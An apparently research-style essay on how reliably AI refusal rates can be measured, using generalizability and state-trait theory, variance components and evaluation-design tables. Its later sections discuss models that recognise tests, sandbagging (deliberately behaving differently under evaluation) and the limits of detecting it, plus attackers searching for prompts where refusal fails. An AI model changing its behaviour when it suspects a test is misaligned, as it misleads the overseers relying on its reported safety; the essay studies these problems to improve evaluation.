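Only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed. The critic passed overall largely because its harm on BBQ and its benefit on TruthfulQA partly cancelled out. Failing the test doesn't prove that a scaffold has an effect. Map-reduce failed because its interval reached +2.07, even though it changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.2 points.

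Changes can also cancel out across models and across items. ReAct passed on sycophancy even though it raised DeepSeek's score by 6.8 points. In a separate control test of factual questions, map-reduce lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 points but changed whether the answer was correct in 30.9 per cent of cases. Some of those changes would have happened on any rerun, but a stable average still does not show that the items work the same way.

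Developers of models that refuse nearly all harmful requests would need a margin much smaller than 2 points, because a 2-point drop in the refusal rate could double the number of failures.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests under each of two personas and its answers are independent, a tester needs about 3,900 answers under each persona for an 80 per cent chance of passing with a 2-point margin. With 100 answers under each, the interval would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate, so the model couldn't pass. Using the same requests under both personas reduces the number of answers needed, because differences in the requests' difficulty then cancel out.

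## Whether refusal is a trait, a state or a stable pattern of reactions

An equivalence test can show that a model's refusal rate barely changes between two conditions. Many of the changes in published studies are far too large to pass such a test. These changes could mean that the model has no stable tendency to refuse, that it has a stable tendency partly hidden by the conditions, or that the way it reacts to conditions is itself stable. Psychologists have debated similar possibilities for human behaviour since the 1960s, and have developed a statistical theory to distinguish them.

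### Latent state-trait theory

The theory assumes that nobody can measure a trait outside a situation. It divides each observed score into three parts:

score = trait + state residual + error

*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* formally defines a trait as the score expected from a person when the situation is unknown. The state residual is the amount by which the present situation raises or lowers that expected score, and error is the rest of the observed score.

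Suppose a model refuses to write the fake bank message 70 per cent of the time across all settings, but only 40 per cent of the time after half an hour of sympathetic chat. If it refuses once after such a chat, that refusal, scored as 1, is the sum of a trait of 0.70, a state residual of −0.30 and an error of 0.60.

Over many people and occasions, the variances of the three parts add up to the total variance. The trait's share of the total is called consistency, the state residual's share is called occasion specificity, and their sum is reliability. In G-study terms, the trait variance is σ²(p), while the state variance combines σ²(c), which comes from the effect a situation has on everyone, and σ²(pc), which comes from the effect it has on one person in particular.

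*Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (Tinhof and Mayer, 2025) explains how to separate these effects by measuring the same people in the same known situations on at least two occasions. In its example, 425 people completed one personality questionnaire about how they are offline and another about how they are online, then repeated both about 11 days later. Each person has one trait level for each situation, and the squared correlation between the two traits is the share of variance they have in common. If being online changed everyone by the same amount, the correlation would be 1.

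Across the three invented models used earlier, refusal rates under the neutral prompt and under the persona correlate at 0.5, so the two conditions share only 25 per cent of their variance.

AI testers have one advantage over psychologists because they can send a model an identical conversation as often as necessary, while people remember the first session and never meet exactly the same situation twice. However, Tinhof and Mayer's full statistical model generally needs 300 to 500 people, and even Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192 language models.

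### The debate about human personality

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate to the psychologist Walter Mischel, who argued that traits predict behaviour poorly. The correlation between a person's self-reported trait and a matching behaviour is typically about 0.3, so the trait accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in that behaviour.

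In later studies, people reported several times a day how talkative, anxious or organised they were at that moment. The share of the variance in these reports that lies between people, called the intraclass correlation (ICC), is usually around 0.2 to 0.4. Bauditz and colleagues cite values of 0.18 to 0.33, and *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* found 0.16 to 0.26 in more than 900 people. The reports therefore vary more within a person than between people, although some of the variation within a person is measurement error.

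The ICC also depends on the situations. It ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 in a laboratory study by Bauditz and colleagues, where everyone took part in the same kind of structured online discussion. The similarity of the situations probably reduced the variation within people. A refusal test with a single system prompt can make models look more consistent in the same way.

A trait can be stable even if its ICC is low. *Change is Hard* (2026) describes Seymour Epstein's finding that people look much more consistent when researchers average their behaviour over many occasions. If the ICC for one moment is 0.3, the average of 20 independent moments has a reliability of 0.90. William Fleeson accordingly treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary behaviour, which varies widely around a very stable centre.

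Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed another kind of stability, an "if-then" pattern. Two people may talk equally often on average, but one talks mostly to friends and the other mostly to strangers. If each pattern recurs, it is a lasting feature of that person that the average doesn't show.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72 to 74 per cent of psychological variance lies within persons, but those persons are 1,667 Reddit users, not language models. The researchers took three posts by each user and had GPT-4o answer questionnaire items as if it were the author. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) later describes the work as applying these methods to "language-model behavior", which could wrongly suggest that the figure describes language models.

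The 72 to 74 per cent also includes measurement error, which may be substantial. Two methods of extracting features from the same posts gave trait scores that correlated at only 0.06 on average. The figure is therefore uncertain even for people, and it does not estimate how much a model's refusals vary.

### What counts as the person

A trait is by definition a property of a person, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of a person. The equivalent could be the weights, which are the numbers a developer sets by training. It could also be the weights together with a system prompt, which is what a customer of a finished product uses, or the character the model plays.

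The choice can completely change the result. The variance shares estimated earlier from Li and colleagues' Big Five personas support three very different statements about traits:

| What counts as the person | Share due to traits | Share due to states and noise |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 14% (models) | 86% (personas, interaction and noise) |
| The character | 67% (personas) | 33% (models, interaction and noise) |
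| The weights with a system prompt | About 98% (models, personas and interaction) | About 2% (noise) |

The last row is so high partly because each test was a single message, so the conversation could not vary.

A developer releasing weights that anyone can prompt should use the first definition. The middle definition suits a company that wants to move a character from one model to another without changing the character's behaviour. A company with a fixed system prompt can use the last definition, and will then count only changes within its product as states.

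Software around the model raises the same problem. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to GPT-4o-mini alone and inside two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL. When the prompt described a location such as a bar or a workplace, the conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points for the model alone, 4 to 6 points in CAMEL and nearly 20 points in AutoGen, on a scale with a maximum of 60. The weights were the same in all three setups. We can treat them as one person and the framework as part of the situation, or treat the three deployed systems as different people who react differently.

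### Refusal as a trait of the model

Treating refusal as a trait of the weights makes sense because developers train the weights and then use them in every product and conversation. Any change that training makes to refusal should therefore have some effect everywhere. For example, the two models that imitate DeepSeek R1 refused no attacks under any persona. The refusal strictness factor, which links refusal rates on different benchmarks of harmful requests, is also consistent with treating refusal as a trait.

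The models' share ranged from 14 per cent for the Big Five personas to 38 per cent for the conversation histories in Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment and 76 per cent for the Bengali and English prompts in BanglaSafe. These shares have the same form as a human ICC, but they describe averages over many requests, which contain less noise than one person's report at one moment. They are also based on compliance or unsafe answers rather than refusal. Even so, a range this wide suggests that no single number describes how trait-like a model's safety is.

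The largest study of traits in AI agents comes from Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models. They first subtracted the average effects of the task and the scaffold, so in their analysis the "person" is the underlying model. They then tested 318 features of what the agents did and wrote:

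| Test, applied in order | Features remaining |
|---|---|
| Reliable for the same model on the same task | 179 |
| Differences between models also carry over to other tasks | 118 |
| Models account for at least 10% of the remaining variance | 79 |

The 79 features form six broad traits, such as how often a model states a plan. This is good evidence that some behaviour is tied to a model's weights and persists across tasks and scaffolds. But three quarters of the features tested failed, and the tests were fairly lenient. A feature needed an average correlation of only 0.3 between tasks, and could pass the last test even if 90 per cent of its remaining variance was within models.

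None of the six traits concerns refusal. The records come from programming, research, tool use and similar work, where a model usually has little reason to refuse. A model's habit of planning aloud could be much more stable than its response to a request for help impersonating a bank.

### Refusal as a product of the conversation

A language model computes each word from all the text before it, including the system prompt, the persona, the earlier messages and the request. Even an empty system prompt is a condition, so every test measures refusals in a particular context. On this view, a refusal rate describes both the model and the set of conversations used to test it.

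Evidence on refusal supports part of this argument. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) found that roles and personality traits in a system prompt could lower refusal of harmful requests and raise refusal of harmless ones in three open-weight models. Lee goes further and explains refusal by the "pressure" in a conversation, but infers that pressure partly from the responses it is meant to explain. Without an independent measure of pressure, we can use Lee's account to summarise a session, but not to predict when the model will next refuse.

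Sycophancy is a more controlled example. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) had models complete questionnaires and then measured their behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. When Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave answers that favoured independence, they then behaved in a strongly non-sycophantic way in the same conversation. This effect disappeared when the questionnaire was in another conversation, and sycophancy in the two set-ups correlated at about −0.9. Behaviour on the other tasks stayed stable, so the conversation can heavily affect one part of a model's behaviour without affecting others as much.

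In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected more than two million answers to personality questionnaires and concluded that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. The main tests used a temperature of zero and 250 random orders of the questions. The abstract reports 25 models, while the methods section lists 29, some of which were used only in the reasoning experiments.

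Changing the order of the questions changed the answers only when earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. Keeping this history made answers more variable in models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. Answers generally varied more when models wrote out their reasoning.

Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3, so small changes in answers can produce about this much variation. Tosato and colleagues also focus on how much each model varies rather than how that variation compares with the differences between models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English, five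 times in each language. The results depended on the language but were reproducible enough to identify which model had produced them.

Yu and colleagues found large changes in personality scores after prompts about life events. For GPT-4o-mini, a prompt about divorce lowered the extraversion score by 10.3 points and raised the neuroticism score by 11.6. But the prompts told the model to consider that the event had happened to it. The model may have answered as a recently divorced person would, in which case the result shows that it can play a role, not that an underlying personality is unstable.

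The conversation can't be the only source of refusal, because different models can respond very differently to identical prompts, as they did in BanglaSafe.

### What self-reports reveal about refusal

Tosato et al. and Yu et al. both rely on questionnaires, so their results are relevant to refusal only if a model's answers about itself are related to its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested this with 300 questions written for language models. One of the traits it measured, guardedness, includes caution and refusing ambiguous requests.

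Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and its profile barely changed between runs. The study also collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user prompts. Three language models judged all of these responses, and human raters judged a sample of 300. The human and model judges broadly agreed on which models were guarded, with a correlation of 0.63. The models' self-reported guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings (95 per cent interval −0.49 to +0.16).

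Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated its behaviour as slightly more guarded than average. A model's description of itself can therefore be very stable without predicting its behaviour well.

Of the personality studies, this one comes closest to measuring refusal, but guardedness is broader than refusal. An automated count of refusal phrases might have provided a direct check, but it disagreed with the human ratings, and the study did not interpret it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap for behaviour unrelated to refusal. The agents' six traits had an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 with self-reported Big Five scores.

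How stable a model's questionnaire answers are is therefore only weak evidence of whether its refusal behaviour is stable. A questionnaire may predict behaviour better when it comes earlier in the same conversation as the behaviour, but the sycophancy results suggest that this can happen because the model's answers influence what it does next.

### Refusal as a stable pattern of reactions

In Jordan's results, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini complied with the small requests at almost the same average rate, 35 and 36 per cent, over the three conversation histories in the earlier table. But placing the large request first raised compliance by 36.5 points in Opus 5 and by only 5.2 points in GPT-5 mini, compared with the small request alone. The other two readings don't explain this difference, because the models had similar averages and received the same kind of history.

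If a model reacts this way every time, the reaction is as much a property of the model as its average is. The σ²(pc) component, which counts as error when a tester wants one overall score, then helps predict how each model will behave. A developer could use it to decide which situations need more training, and a customer could avoid a model that reacts badly to the situations its users are likely to create.

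This reading holds only if the reactions recur. They did when Jordan, and separately Li and colleagues, repeated the same prompts. Li and colleagues also found that the personas ranked similarly in all four models, and most alike in the two sizes of Qwen3.5. Much of the pattern is therefore common to the four models, though closely related models may share more of it because they had similar training.

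Studies of other behaviour find similar patterns. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured 20 aspects of behaviour in nine models when they made decisions in the first person, gave advice or carried out tasks. The paper calls these settings registers, although they differ in task as well as language. A model's profiles in different settings correlated at 0.76 on average, but individual correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. The two advice settings were the most similar, at 0.89. Part of a model's profile seems to stay the same across settings, while the rest changes with the kind of task.

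Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, studied police officer personas, mainly in the small model Gemma 3 4B. In each scenario, the model chose between six reasonable actions. The scenario accounted for 38.9 per cent of the variance and the persona's average effect for 3.8 per cent. Neither accounted for the remaining 57.3 per cent.

Yost and colleagues argue that the remainder is structured rather than random because ties were rare, at 5.3 per cent. This is weak evidence, since random choices need not produce ties. Their repeated runs are stronger evidence, because the choices were distributed almost identically each time and trait scores had intraclass correlations above 0.86. Much of the remainder could therefore come from particular personas reacting to particular scenarios. But the analysis treats each character as the "person", so the 57.3 per cent doesn't measure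 how differently models react. The study also concerns choices between acceptable actions, not refusal.

The 3.8 per cent is compatible with the 67 per cent that Li and colleagues found for personas. Yost and colleagues divided up the variation in individual choices, which differ greatly between scenarios, whereas Li and colleagues used rates averaged over many requests and chose much more extreme personas.

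Repeating the same prompts shows only that a model reacts consistently to those prompts. An if-then pattern is more useful if the "if" covers a type of situation, such as any conversation in which the user first makes an excessive request. To test whether a pattern is that general, researchers would estimate each model's reactions with one set of requests and wordings, then predict its refusals with another.

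In Jordan's small additional test on benchmark requests, starting with an excessive request made Opus 5 less compliant, so the pattern did not carry over. Opus 5's reaction was repeatable, but "if the user starts with an excessive request, then Opus 5 becomes more compliant" describes it too generally.

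## How many conditions a safety claim needs

A model's average refusal rate can be useful even when the model reacts to each condition in its own way, as long as the tester averages over enough conditions. A D-study uses the variance components estimated in a G-study to predict how many conditions are enough.

### A D-study with invented components

The components below are invented and describe single answers, scored 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The last column shows the square root of each component, which gives its typical size in percentage points.

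| Component | Variance | Typical size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.010 | 10 |
| Condition | 0.004 | 6 |
| Item | 0.060 | 24 |
| Model by condition | 0.006 | 8 |
| Model by item | 0.020 | 14 |
| Condition by item | 0.010 | 10 |
| Residual | 0.090 | 30 |

The interaction between model and condition accounts for only 3 per cent of the total variance of 0.200, but a model's own reaction to a condition typically moves its refusal rate by about 8 points. That is close to the 7 points for the Big Five personas and about half the 15 points for BanglaSafe.

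Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to each model in one condition. The relative error, which matters to someone who only wants to rank the models, is

0.020 / 200 + 0.006 / 1 + 0.090 / 200 = 0.00655

and G is 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.00655), or 0.60. Nearly all of the error comes from the 0.006 in the middle, and more requests don't reduce it. With 2,000 requests G is 0.62, and an endless list would only raise it to 0.625. More conditions help much more:

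| Requests | Conditions | Answers per model | G | Φ | Typical error in the refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 10.4 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 7 | 1,400 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 15 | 3,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.3 |

Reaching a generalizability coefficient (G) of 0.90 requires seven conditions. The dependability coefficient (Φ) requires fifteen to reach the same value, because it is based on absolute error, which also includes the main effects of conditions and items.

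If a buyer requires a refusal rate of at least 75 per cent, a model that averages only 65 per cent over all conditions would pass a test in one condition about one time in six. It would pass a test in fifteen conditions less than one time in 500.

Repeating each request adds much less than testing in more conditions. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request. For Llama 3.1 8B, three runs raised agreement with the most common label over 20 runs from 92.5 to about 95 per cent. In the invented example, though, running 200 requests three times in one condition would raise G from 0.60 to at most 0.62, while spreading the 600 answers over three conditions would raise it to 0.82.

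Stanford AIMS Lab uses a G of 0.90 as an example target, but the number of conditions needed to reach it depends on how much the models differ. If the variance between models were 0.005 instead of 0.010, it would take fifteen conditions instead of seven. Buyers often choose between models with similar scores, so they may need more conditions than a study of a mixed group of models would suggest.

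The number of conditions needed also depends on components that the tester has only estimated. A G of 0.90 would require four conditions if the true interaction between model and condition were half as large as the estimate, and thirteen if it were twice as large.

### Dividing up a fixed number of answers

Testers usually have a limited budget. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, one facet can substitute for another only up to a point, and the same is true of requests and conditions. These are the results of dividing 1,000 answers per model in different ways, using the same invented components:

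| Requests | Conditions | G | Φ | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 10.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 9.1 |

A test with ten requests has nearly as much error as a test with one condition, because a few unusually hard or easy requests can shift the score. The best division is about 58 requests in 17 conditions for ranking models, and about 90 requests in 11 conditions for measuring the level of refusal.

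These designs send every request in every condition. A tester who only wants an average can save a great deal by sending each request in one condition, chosen at random. If 200 requests are spread over twenty conditions, ten to each, the relative error is

0.006 / 20 + (0.020 + 0.090) / 200 = 0.00085

and G is 0.92. Φ is 0.88. This takes only 200 answers per model, the same number as the one-condition test with a G of 0.60. All the models must get the same pairs of request and condition, or the differences between them will partly reflect which pairs each one received.

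Ten requests, however, are too few to measure refusal in a particular condition, and the tester can't separate the effect of a condition from the effect of the requests assigned to it. A sensible plan is therefore to estimate the variance components with a small pilot that runs every request under every condition, then spread the requests over many conditions in the main test.

Random combinations also help when a claim covers several kinds of condition. Suppose that persona, register and conversation history each interact with the model as strongly as the single condition facet did, and that the three don't affect one another. Their combined interaction is then 0.018, and reaching a G of 0.90 takes nineteen conditions, each with its own persona, register and history. Testing every combination of nineteen personas, nineteen registers and nineteen histories would take 6,859 conditions and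 rank the models only slightly more accurately.

### Projections from published results

The same calculation works for the real studies whose variance shares appear in earlier sections. If a test with one condition has a coefficient of G, it needs 9 × (1 − G) / G conditions to reach 0.90. For Φ, the error also includes the main effect of the conditions.

| Conditions varied | G for one condition | Conditions for a G of 0.90 | Range from the 95% interval for G | Conditions for a Φ of 0.90 |
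|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five personas | 0.43 | 12 | 1 to 47 | 55 |
| Conversation histories (door-in-the-face) | 0.54 | 8 | 2 to 60 | 15 |
| Scaffolds (sycophancy only) | 0.73 | 4 | 1 to 19 | 4 |
| Bengali and English prompts | 0.78 | 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 |

The ranges for the first three rows are wide because those studies tested only four to nine models each. BanglaSafe tested eighteen, so its range is much narrower. All four rows use rates of unsafe answers, compliance or sycophancy rather than refusal. The projections treat each list of requests as fixed, so they leave out the error from choosing one list over another.

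Reaching a Φ of 0.90 takes 55 personas because the Big Five personas shifted all the models together so strongly. A tester with milder personas would need fewer. Testing 55 personas still wouldn't justify extending the safety claim to Bengali or to long conversations.

A D-study should also cover the judges and their instructions. Messing projected the error for 360 designs of the AILuminate test, against a baseline of 141 answers, each labelled once by one judge with one set of instructions. Using three judges and three sets of instructions would cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. A full design with five sets of instructions, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only about another 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost. The full design still has three judges, so it would not further reduce the largest source of error, the difference in strictness between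 judges.

Messing advises testers to run a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in deployment, and to use it to find the largest source of error. In a demonstration with the general-knowledge test MMLU, the pilot had 30 questions. In another check, a pilot one eighth the size of the full study led to the same broad advice about what to increase.

The advice differed between tests, so no single number of conditions will suit every evaluation. For MMLU, the questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in the average score and the wording of the prompts for less than 3 per cent, so adding questions was the best use of a small budget. A pilot also has to exclude variants that change the task. One version of the MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of the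 variance due to prompts to 70 per cent.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* projects that G for an average safety score would rise from 0.25 with four scaffolds and four benchmarks to 0.51 with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks. Almost all of the gain comes from the extra benchmarks, since tripling the benchmarks alone would give about 0.50. By the same kind of extrapolation, reaching 0.80 would take about 48 benchmarks.

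That figure is only a rough guide. It assumes that extra benchmarks would reduce all of the error, and it starts from an estimate of G with a 95 per cent interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Three benchmarks would be enough if G were 0.88, but no number would be enough if it were 0.00. A developer who wants to make a claim about refusal alone would do better to test more conditions than to add benchmarks.

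### Short adaptive tests

Testers could test more conditions by using fewer requests in each. An adaptive test chooses each request according to the model's earlier answers, as some school examinations do. If a model refuses a request of medium difficulty, the program next sends one that models refuse less often. A request provides the most information when the model is about equally likely to refuse or comply, and when the probability of refusal rises sharply with the model's general tendency to refuse.

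Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated items on three quarters of their models and tested the method on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. For several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the full benchmark score, which cut the amount of testing by 97 to 99 per cent.

The short test recovers the score in only one condition. If 200 requests in that condition have a G of 0.60, ten well-chosen requests that reproduce their result can't have a much higher G.

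Running the short test in thirty conditions would take about as many answers as running all 296 of the study's HarmBench items in one condition. But the program selects requests by their difficulty, which the researchers estimated without varying the persona or the register. If a persona makes fraud requests much harder to refuse but doesn't affect weapons requests, the program will select the wrong requests and its estimate of the model's level will be wrong. Testers would first need to check how much difficulty shifts between conditions, which requires many models and a longer list of requests.

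### Claims that no condition fails

An average can hide a serious failure. A model that refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests in nineteen conditions and 10 per cent in the twentieth averages 93.6 per cent. The claim "this model refuses harmful requests whatever the setting" covers the twentieth condition too, and neither G nor Φ applies to that claim.

To test a claim like this, the tester has to define failure. For example, a condition could count as a failure if the model writes the fake bank message in any of ten attempts. Suppose that a share q of all conditions would lead to failure. The chance that n randomly drawn conditions include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5 per cent:

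q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Conditions tested without a failure | Upper bound on the share that fail |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty conditions would give a precise average in the invented example, but a model that passes in all twenty could therefore still fail in one condition out of seven. One failure in 59 conditions raises the upper bound from 5 per cent to about 8.

The table assumes that the tester notices every failing condition. If the model complies half the time in a failing condition and the tester tries each condition once, the tester will miss half of the failing conditions, and the bound for twenty conditions doubles to 28 per cent. If the model complies one time in ten, trying twenty conditions once each gives no useful bound. Trying each condition ten times would find about 65 per cent of the failing ones and give a bound of 21 per cent.

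Random sampling is the harder assumption to meet. Nobody has a list of every possible conversation, so the tester needs a defined source to draw from, such as the system prompts a company's customers used in a given month. A tester who instead writes ten personas, five registers and six histories can draw at random from the 300 combinations, but the bound will apply only to those 300.

Even a perfect random sample of conditions doesn't represent users who search for weak ones. If 1 per cent of conditions fail, someone who tries 299 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that fails. Most people who search need fewer tries, because they keep what nearly worked, change it a little and try again. Even trying Panda and Rai's eleven styles of rewriting in turn seems to have found far more failures than any single style did.

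A successful search also changes which conditions other people use. Once someone posts a working prompt online, a condition that made up a tiny part of the universe may account for a large share of the harmful requests the model receives. The 1 per cent bound was correct when the tester sampled the conditions, but it no longer describes how people use the model.

To assess the risk from users who deliberately search for failures, a tester can measure how much effort it takes to find one, for example by giving skilled attackers a fixed number of hours or an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts. The result depends on the attackers' skill, so it is not a bound on the share of conditions in which the model fails. A developer who expects both ordinary and malicious users needs both this measurement and a bound on that share.

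### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, adding conditions won't reveal the difference, because every condition is part of a test. This is another case of Brennan's "problem of one". The model's reaction to being tested is counted as part of its general tendency to refuse, so G could be 0.95 and the bound on failing conditions could be 1 per cent even if the model refused much less often in ordinary use.

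Recent models often consider this possibility. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The figure does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour as a result.

One of Anthropic's measures comes closer to this. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested seems connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of the conversations, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

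In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that even this leaves out what readers most need, because Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might refuse more often to look safe, or less often because it assumes that nobody will be harmed. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell whether the published refusal rate is too high or too low.

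Neither the 96 nor the 43 per cent comes from a test of refusal, so the rate for a list of harmful requests could be quite different. A tester could measure the effect on refusal by comparing responses to the same requests in settings that look more and less like a test. This would still miss the effect of any cue that both settings share.

Another approach is to look for unusual patterns in the answers. Suppose models with a given overall tendency to refuse turn down one request 90 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time. Such a model has a 63 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.7) of refusing the first and answering the second, but only a 3 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.3) of doing the reverse, although both patterns contain one refusal. Person-fit statistics combine these probabilities over the whole test to measure how unusual a model's answers are.

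Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 196 HarmBench requests to test whether a person-fit statistic could detect sandbagging, their term for a model deliberately behaving differently in a test. They used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In the selective versions, the model was cautious only about the kind of harm it usually handled worst, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The statistic caught at least 80 per cent of selective sandbagging, at a threshold that also flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models.

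The value of a flag depends on how common sandbagging is. If 5 models in 100 sandbag selectively, the method would flag about 4 of them and 9 or 10 of the other 95, so about 70 per cent of the flags would be false alarms. A flag is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't prove that the model is sandbagging.

The method is also weakest in the case that matters most here, when a model becomes more cautious about everything. Its pattern of answers then looks like that of an ordinary model with a stricter level of refusal. To detect this change, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare the model's level in a 40-item test with its level in earlier tests. But a model that suspects it is being tested in almost every test will probably have suspected this in the earlier ones too, so its level may not change. The sandbagging in the study also followed explicit instructions, and a model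 that adjusts its behaviour without being told to may leave different traces.

### What an evaluation report should state

Official guidance doesn't yet cover most of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March 2026. In a response, researchers at Princeton quote the draft as focusing on what models can do, although the draft adds that many of its practices also apply to other properties. The researchers urge NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right.

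A separate report, NIST AI 800-3, is closer to generalizability theory. NIST analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, using a statistical model that divides up the variance, and estimates "generalized accuracy" as well as accuracy on the benchmark itself. A refusal report needs a similar distinction between the conditions it tested and all the conditions its claim covers.

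An international group of government AI institutes published a guide to automated evaluations in July 2026. NAAIMES (2026) counts refusal testing as a kind of safeguard testing and leaves it out of scope, along with the interpretation of results. Evaluators who want to support a claim about refusal therefore have to go beyond these documents. The following details would let a reader judge how far a refusal score generalises:

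| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The universe of conditions | All system prompts that business customers used in October |
| How the tester chose the conditions | Fifteen drawn at random before any testing |
| The model version and the date of the test | The version on sale on 10 November |
| The requests | 200 harmful and 200 harmless, with separate results |
| Runs and temperature | One run of each request in each condition, at the product's normal temperature |
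| The judges | Three models from different companies, with their agreement with human labels |
| Results in each condition | Refusal rates in all fifteen, including the lowest |
| The margin of error | An interval that includes variation between conditions and judges |
| Missing answers | Results with unreadable answers excluded, and with them counted as failures |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | How often it did, and how its refusals differed when it did |

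Developers should choose the conditions in advance because they could otherwise test many set-ups and publish the best one. Messing cites evidence that a developer tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the top score. Messing projects that choosing the best of 27 would add about 41 points to a model's rating if one judge with one set of instructions decided the contests, but only about 7 with three judges and five sets of instructions.

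Confidence intervals are often too narrow. Some benchmarks base them only on repeated runs of the same items, and OpenAI warns in a system card that its own method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing reanalysed a leaderboard of 17 models for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, to include the variation between six pieces of agent software. The published intervals separated four of the sixteen pairs of neighbouring models, but the intervals that included this variation separated none.

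More data can make a confidence interval less trustworthy when the interval is based on one judge and one set of instructions. On Chatbot Arena, standard 95 per cent intervals of this kind contained the average over all the judges and instructions only 78 per cent of the time with 2,000 contests. They did better with 100 contests, because extra contests narrow the interval without correcting for the choice of judge.

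*Safety Under Scaffolding* recommends publishing a table of results for each kind of safety in each configuration, with no overall score. It also recommends stating how many requests it takes, on average, for a configuration to produce one more unsafe answer than the model alone would. Map-reduce lowered the average rate of safe answers by 7.3 points, which means one extra unsafe answer about every 14 requests (1 / 0.073). This measure is easy to understand, but it depends on the mix of requests in the test. A company whose users rarely ask for anything harmful would see an extra unsafe answer much less often.

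Much of the published research also omits basic details. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites an audit of 4,766 academic papers in which only 18.4 per cent stated the date of the evaluation. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a reader who doesn't know the date may not be able to tell which version a refusal rate describes.

With the invented components and the fifteen conditions in the table, a developer could write: "Over the system prompts our business customers used in October, this model refuses 82 per cent of harmful requests, with a margin of error of 6.5 points." If the refusal rate was at least 60 per cent in all fifteen conditions, the developer should add that it could still be below 60 per cent for up to 18 per cent of the customers' prompts.
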